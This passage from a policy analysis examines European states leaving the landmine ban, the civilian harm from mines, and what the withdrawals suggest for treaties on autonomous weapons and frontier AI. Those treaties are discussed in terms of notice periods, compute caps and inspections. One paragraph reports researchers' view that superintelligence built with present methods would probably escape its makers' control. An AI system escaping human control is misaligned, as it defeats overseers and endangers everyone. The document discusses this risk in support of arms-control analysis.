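The evidence on civilian harm is much stronger. Civilians made up 84 per cent of the people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2023 whose status was recorded. The harm also lasts for decades. Parts of Bosnia remain contaminated nearly thirty years after its war, and Türk's office counted at least 58 states and territories with anti-personnel mines in the ground in 2025.

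Supporters of withdrawal point in reply to promises made in Finland and Lithuania to lay mines only in wartime, keep good records and clear the mines later. Waiting for a war would spare civilians in peacetime, unlike a permanently mined border, but it would do little for people who come home afterwards if the records are bad.

Blagden found that armies had rarely marked and mapped their minefields properly. The officers who endorsed his study listed the conditions under which armies had done so. In those cases, both sides had disciplined professional armies, the war was short and fairly static, and the army laying the mines had time to mark them and the money and political will to clear them quickly. At a follow-up seminar in Manila in 1997, several participants said that the wars between India and Pakistan had met these conditions, so careful use is possible.

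The five states would have strong reason to clear their minefields after a war, because the land would be their own. But they would not control how long the war lasted or how fast the front moved, and Finland referred in its notice of withdrawal to preparing for long and large-scale warfare. Russia's experience in 2023 is a warning. Its army had months to prepare its defences, yet Watling and Reynolds report that once the fighting forced it to depart from its manuals, its minefields no longer matched its plans.

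Another proposal is to use mines that destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. The United States sent Ukraine such mines. The ICRC objects that the mechanisms fail, and probably fail more often in battle than in tests. Tollefsen and Evans cite an official American review of the 1991 Gulf War, which found failure rates significantly higher than tests had predicted. They also point to the Russian PFM-1S, whose faulty self-destruct mechanism can leave the mine in a sensitive state. If 1 per cent of a million such mines failed, 10,000 would stay live, and because deminers could not tell which ones, they would have to treat the whole area as dangerous.

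A minefield contains fewer live mines once most of them have destroyed themselves, so the ICRC goes too far when it says the evidence does not support any reduction in harm. Its better argument is that an army may use enough self-destructing mines to cancel the benefit of the timer, because artillery and aircraft can scatter them repeatedly and in huge quantities where nobody can fence or map them. The mines are also fully dangerous to civilians until the timer runs out.

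Estonia's argument that Russia would mine the country anyway is harder to answer. If Russia did, the defender's mines would be only part of the danger. They would still injure people, though, and how many would depend mostly on how well the defender recorded where it laid them.

### Whether leaving damages the law

Droege and Brehm argue that withdrawals make a treaty less credible, discourage other states from joining, and so make mines more likely to spread. They object most to the idea that a threatened state may set aside the rules. They argue that this leads either to a double standard, in which some states obey and others do not, or to every state abandoning the rules. They point out that the laws of war exist for the worst moments, when a state is most tempted to drop them.

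Sean Watts, a law-of-war scholar at West Point, argues instead that a lawful exit is the system working as intended. The five states' conduct supports him on procedure. They gave notice, explained their reasons, and stayed bound for six months. Ukraine stayed in the treaty and laid mines anyway, which Mine Action Review calls the most serious violation of the ban on use by any party in the treaty's history. Droege and Brehm mention withdrawal and violation together, but a violation by a member, unlike an open withdrawal, leaves the other members unsure what membership means.

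Watts's point answers the charge that the five states behaved improperly, but a lawful exit can still do damage. Their example might persuade other governments to follow, or make the weapon respectable again.

Verdirame and colleagues also fear that weak conventional defences will push frightened European states towards nuclear weapons, an argument the critics rarely address. They cite Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, who suggested in March 2025 that Poland should look at acquiring them. They think giving up the mine ban helps to protect more important limits on weapons. This argument is speculative because it assumes that mines would reassure a government enough to change its mind about a nuclear bomb, and their case for the mines' effectiveness is too weak to support that assumption.

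### Mines in production, none reported laid

The ICRC lawyers predicted that the mines would spread and that armies would use them more. Plans to produce mines followed within a year of the withdrawals. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Finland was moving to restart domestic production and build a million anti-personnel mines. Finland had destroyed about that many to comply with the treaty. Poland also has production plans, and Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) puts the two countries' combined planned output in the millions.

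Overton (2026), in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades*, objected on behalf of Action on Armed Violence, a British charity, that the plan endangers civilians and erodes the rules that protect them. Deminers destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines worldwide in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), and Finland plans to build almost nine times that number. Stored mines do not injure civilians, however, so the comparison would matter much more if soldiers laid them or Finland sold them abroad.

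The intentions of the three Baltic states are less clear. In their statements while leaving, they defended the freedom to use mines, but none committed to buying or laying any.

*Landmine Monitor 2026*, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' annual survey, found no new use in any of the five states. The ABC News report *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) lists Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, along with armed groups in a dozen other countries. The predicted spread of production has occurred in at least two countries, but the predicted increase in use has not occurred in any of the five. However, Poland, the last to leave, had been out of the treaty for only nine months when the survey appeared.

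Some of the spread of anti-personnel mines began before the withdrawals, so they did not cause it. The United States announced two transfers of the mines to Ukraine, in November and December 2024, months before any of the five countries gave notice. Ukraine also seems to be making its own, including some for drones to drop, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). American policy had favoured mines earlier, when Mark Esper, then defence secretary, defended them as indispensable in a 2020 memo. The United States loosened its policy again in December 2025. It never joined the treaty, so it did not need a European precedent to do this, though the withdrawals meant that several allies could now use the same weapon when fighting alongside it.

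### Who has followed

Verdirame and colleagues urged Britain to prepare to withdraw next, from both the mine ban and the cluster munitions ban. They asked how it could command a northern European force whose other members used weapons it considered illegal. They also wanted Britain to decide before sending any troops to Ukraine, because the Ottawa treaty blocks withdrawal during a war. Ben Wallace, a former defence secretary, wrote in the foreword to their paper that lawyers applying the treaty had hindered British help for Ukraine.

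Membership figures confirm that neither Britain nor any other country has followed the five out of the treaty. The Landmine Monitor (2025) counted 166 parties in December 2025, including the Marshall Islands and Tonga, which had joined that year, and the five that were withdrawing. Without those five there were 161, and Lebanon joined in May 2026, bringing the total to 162, the number ABC News reported in November. A sixth withdrawal would have reduced it to 161.

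Lebanon joined the treaty even though it borders Israel, which is not a member and has fought several wars on Lebanese soil. This counts against the prediction that the exits would stop threatened states from joining. But one new member does not make up for the loss of five, especially when the five had armies that might want the mines.

### The casualty figures for 2025

*Landmine Monitor 2026*, published on 24 November 2026, counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) gives 1,955 dead and 4,930 injured. The other 44 are in neither group, presumably because nobody recorded whether they survived. The total includes casualties from all types of mines and other unexploded munitions, so anti-personnel mines caused only some of them.

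The five withdrawals cannot have caused the 2025 casualty figures, because the first took effect only on 27 December of that year. Some of the coverage could easily give readers the impression that they did. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) links the threat to the treaty with the casualties in its headline, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) says that new use, production and acquisition of mines contributed to the toll.

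Myanmar and Syria account for just over half of the total. Myanmar had 1,891 casualties, the most of any country for the third year running, in a civil war where both the army and its opponents use mines widely. Syria had 1,602, more than 50 per cent up on the year before, as people returned to mined homes and fields after the Assad government fell in December 2024. The worldwide total rose by 650 from the Landmine Monitor's 2024 figure of 6,279, and Syria's increase alone was at least 534. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026), published in June, lists 275 casualties for Ukraine, but early figures can be far too low. The same table listed only 745 for Myanmar.

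## What the withdrawals suggest for agreements on autonomous weapons and AI

### Where the talks on autonomous weapons stand

In November 2026 the 128 parties to the CCW, the consensus forum that left mines legal in 1996, met in Geneva and gave a group of government experts two years to draft an "instrument" on autonomous weapons. They did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The experts will meet for ten days a year, must agree by consensus, and will recommend a legal form for the text when they report in 2028. The word "negotiate" does not appear in the decision, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the adopted document.

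*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a binding ban. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft treaty within a year. The United States argued that a non-binding document would be easier to update and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It proposed taking until the end of 2029 to produce a first version. Russia also resisted, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the diluted result to opposition from both countries. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the talks, called it a significant step forward, which is fair in one respect, because the experts' previous mandate allowed them only to collect elements for a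 text.

The experts had agreed on those elements in September. Under them, armed forces should keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command, limit the targets, area and duration of an operation, and be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. The ICRC objected that the list mostly restates general principles of the laws of war. It wanted the experts to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour their users cannot predict, but the list contains neither ban.

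### How the five states and Ukraine have voted

In December 2024 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine abstained on a UN General Assembly resolution about autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Finland neither abstained nor voted against. The resolution passed by 166 votes to 3.

By November 2025 the three Baltic states had switched to voting in favour, alongside Finland, in the Assembly's disarmament committee. The United Nations voting record shows Poland abstaining again and does not list Ukraine. However, Latvia and Lithuania abstained on some individual paragraphs, including one that Poland supported, which looked ahead to future negotiations. Two days earlier, all five states and Ukraine had abstained on the annual resolution supporting the Mine Ban Convention.

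The Baltic states therefore became more supportive of rules on autonomous weapons in the same year that they gave notice of leaving the mine ban. However, their votes committed them to little. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called the resolution "a modest approach" because it did not start negotiations. None of these governments has yet had to decide whether to accept a binding ban on autonomous weapons.

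### The argument from landmines

The pessimistic argument starts with a state that gives up a weapon while a rival outside the treaty keeps it. When the state later feels threatened and decides the weapon would be useful, the treaty lets it leave within months, and it rebuilds what it gave up. Finland has gone through almost all of these steps and now plans to build a million mines. If an agreement on AI has the same features, a threatened member will probably leave it too.

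The argument could apply to a treaty on autonomous weapons or to a frontier AI agreement. The latter is a proposed treaty that would limit the development of the most capable AI systems, usually by capping the computing power used to train them. Few authors have published either comparison. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks for precedents in nuclear, biological, naval and environmental treaties but not in the Mine Ban Convention. Most of the comparison therefore has to be inferred.

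### A rival outside the treaty

A binding ban on autonomous weapons would probably lack Russia and the United States, as the mine ban does. Russia voted against the UN resolutions on the subject in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and the United States voted against the last two. A new CCW protocol binds only the states that join it. If the Baltic states joined and Russia did not, they could object to one-sided disarmament, as they did with mines. 日本時事新聞 already argues that a protocol without China, North Korea, Russia and the United States would bind Japan while leaving its neighbours' weapons unregulated.

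Supporters of a ban have to choose between staying in the CCW and leaving it to write a strong treaty among themselves, as the pro-ban states did with mines in 1997. Both routes are imperfect. Enough states support them to do the second, since only about 50 governments had publicly backed a mine ban when Canada issued its invitation, although backing a ban is a bigger step than backing negotiations. A partial treaty can achieve a lot, as the mine ban led to the destruction of more than 51 million mines without the great powers, but it is also the kind of treaty that the five states left.

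The other route is to stay in the CCW and accept whatever Russia and the United States will accept. The resulting rules would be weak but would probably last longer, because a threatened state gains little by leaving a treaty that lets it keep its weapons. Lithuania, for instance, left the mine ban but promised to keep following the CCW's 1996 rules on mines. This durability is worth less than it sounds, since Lithuania kept to those rules partly because they allow what it wanted to do.

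Proposals for a frontier AI agreement assume a different membership. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Finke assumes that China and all the NATO states sign. Either agreement would include rival powers, so the complaint about one-sided disarmament would not arise between them.

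The problem could still arise with states outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both countries paused without enforcing the pause on others. They therefore want the coalition to bring in nearly every state, sanction those that refuse, and disrupt dangerous projects if necessary. The parties to the Mine Ban Convention, by contrast, could only express regret when members left.

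Including the rivals in an agreement also makes each withdrawal more serious. The Mine Ban Convention lost five members and still had 161. An AI agreement that lost either the United States or China would probably collapse, because the other would have no reason to keep restraining itself. The landmine record offers little evidence of how likely that is, since the mine ban never depended on any pair of rivals both staying in.

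### Whether members would want the forbidden thing

The five states left the mine ban without publishing any estimate of what anti-personnel mines would add to their defences, and the evidence of the mines' military value is thin. A government may therefore leave a treaty only because it thinks a weapon might help, and governments could easily think that of autonomous weapons. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) lists Ukraine first among the wars in which armies are deploying more autonomous weapons, "particularly drones".

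That evidence is less relevant to autonomous weapons than it appears. A drone that a person steers to its target is not an autonomous weapon, so reports that count all drones together do not show how much armies gain by letting the machine choose the target. Reports on minefields in Ukraine have a similar problem, because they rarely separate anti-personnel mines from other mines. But a government that watches drones dominate a war next door is unlikely to wait for a careful study before it decides to keep the option of using autonomous weapons.

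The scope of a ban affects how likely states are to keep it. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict, and commanders have their own reasons to avoid those. A state under threat would probably miss them less than it would miss a reliable weapon. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be harder to keep. It closely resembles the mine ban, since no soldier chooses the victim of either weapon.

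The most capable AI systems would be far more useful than landmines, to economies as well as armies, so states would be more tempted to leave a frontier AI agreement. Scher and colleagues argue that the reason to stay would also be much stronger. They think artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would probably escape its makers' control if it were built with present methods, and could cause human extinction. If they are right, a state that left the agreement to build it would endanger itself along with everybody else, whereas no state has risked its survival by laying landmines, although armies have sometimes lost soldiers to their own minefields.

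This protection works only if governments believe in the danger and keep believing in it when they are frightened. Finke assumes that the signatories would take the risk from AI about as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s, and suggests that fear of nuclear war is why states accepted nuclear inspections. Finke also expects opinions about AI to change faster than those in other areas of policy. A government that signed out of fear might decide a few years later that its own engineers could manage the risk.

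Even a government that still believed superintelligence was dangerous might leave an agreement not to build it. Estonia argued that Russia would mine the country anyway, and a government could reason similarly about AI. If a rival is going to build superintelligence regardless, staying in the agreement won't prevent the danger, and it might seem better to build it first. This reasoning is weaker for AI than for mines, because a second project could add to the risk or speed up the first. It could still persuade a government that no longer trusted the other members, so an agreement would need a way for members to confirm that nobody was cheating.

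### Rebuilding and hiding

Finland and Poland had destroyed their mines, so they had to restart production, which other governments could observe. An army that gave up autonomous weapons might recover them much faster. If it kept drones that a person must direct, it could in some cases make them autonomous by changing their software. Inspectors would struggle to see the difference from outside, whereas an expert can usually classify a mine by its fuse. A state under pressure might therefore stay in the treaty and secretly break it, and other members would find that harder to respond to than an open withdrawal.

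Training a frontier AI system is harder to hide because it takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Scher and colleagues base their verification scheme on this. Their agreement would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a little less than the computing used for some near-frontier models of 2025, and would monitor runs above 10^22. States would have to keep any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, in monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to these facilities.

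The Mine Ban Convention has no permanent inspectors, but an agreement between rivals who distrust each other would need them. Even with inspectors, the scheme Scher and colleagues propose would cover chips better than research. Better algorithms and data let developers get more capability from the same computing power, so Scher and colleagues also want to restrict some research, using interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. They accept that advances in AI could make their proposal less effective.

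A cap on training also leaves the chips in existence, like a landmine ban that lets members keep their stockpiles. A member that withdrew could use its monitored data centres for a training run above the cap as soon as the agreement stopped binding it, unless the agreement made it surrender them first.

### How long a departing member should wait

The Mine Ban Convention makes a departing state wait six months, and longer if it is at war when the six months end. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement, which falls at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets a notice period of 12 months, during which the departing state gives up its AI chips.

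Finke bases the four months on how fast a competitor could build a data centre, so that members have time to stay ahead. The imagined competitor is a state outside the agreement that was well behind, now has enough chips to train at the permitted limit, and is starting construction. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. The fastest announced schedule for a gigawatt-scale one (a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor) is 12 months.

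A slightly harsher version of this case shows how much the notice period matters. Suppose the outsider starts building a data centre large enough to exceed the limit, and a member gives notice the same day. The member already has data centres that could exceed the limit once its withdrawal takes effect. The table shows which of the two can start a training run above the limit first.

| Notice period | Outsider builds in 4 months | Outsider builds in 12 months |
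|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Finke) | Both can start on the same day | Member starts 8 months earlier |
| 6 months (Mine Ban Convention) | Outsider starts 2 months earlier | Member starts 6 months earlier |
| 12 months, member keeps its chips | Outsider starts 8 months earlier | Both can start on the same day |
| 12 months, member gives up its chips (Scher and colleagues) | Outsider starts; member cannot | Outsider starts; member cannot |

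An eight-month head start would not guarantee finishing first, since a leading member would still have better models and more experienced engineers. But eight months is a long time in this field, where Finke estimates the current American lead over China at about seven months.

Finke's four-month notice period leaves no spare time against a fast builder. If the member notices the construction a month late, the outsider gets a month's head start. The landmine withdrawals suggest that governments would lose more than a month. The Baltic states gave notice 101 days after their defence ministers recommended leaving, and Poland took 155 days. If a member of an AI agreement took 101 days to decide, a fast builder would be more than three months ahead when the notice period ended. A government that could give notice without a parliamentary vote would lose less time.

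A bar on wartime withdrawal, like the one in the Mine Ban Convention, would be worse for the member than any of these notice periods. If the member were at war when its notice expired, it would remain bound until the war ended, while the outsider kept training.

The 12-month rule with surrendered chips has a different purpose. A member that withdrew under it could not win a race, because it would start with no chips to train AI on. That removes the main reason to leave, provided that the remaining members stop the outsider. If they fail, the rule leaves a law-abiding member defenceless, and its government would know this before signing.

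The table also assumes that the competitor is outside the agreement. If it were a member building in secret, the others could suspend the agreement under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, which allows this in response to another party's serious breach. Ukraine lacked this remedy against Russia because Russia was outside the mine ban. The victim of a breach might not have to wait out a notice period, but it would first need convincing evidence.

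### Easy exits and locked doors

An easy exit makes a treaty safer to join. Finke thinks this matters particularly for AI, because governments will want to be able to leave if their assessment of the risks changes. Finke also warns that states are more likely to violate an agreement that gives them too little freedom. Finke would let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. This condition would not have prevented any of the five landmine withdrawals, and it can lead to long disputes. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear treaty.

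Making withdrawal harder can give members a reason to leave early, and the landmine case offers some direct evidence of this. The treaty's bar on wartime withdrawal did not stop Ukraine from laying mines, and it gave the five states a reason to leave while they were still at peace. An AI agreement that barred withdrawal during a war or an international crisis would create the same incentive. A nervous government would have to consider every year whether this was its last chance to leave, and if one important member decided that it was, the others might follow.

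General treaty law would not offer a reliable way out of an agreement that blocks withdrawal either. Finke suggests that if an outsider gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members, this might count as a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, whose language Ukraine borrowed. The claim would probably fail for the same reason as Ukraine's, that the parties foresaw the change. Anyone drafting an AI agreement today would expect an outsider to try to catch up, and a clause addressing that possibility would be evidence that the parties foresaw it.

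A limited term might ease the problem. Finke proposes a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits. A government that knew a review was due in two years might wait for it instead of leaving. Members of the Mine Ban Convention never had that choice, because the convention has no end date. But Finke acknowledges that companies expecting the limits to lapse could spend the final months preparing to race.
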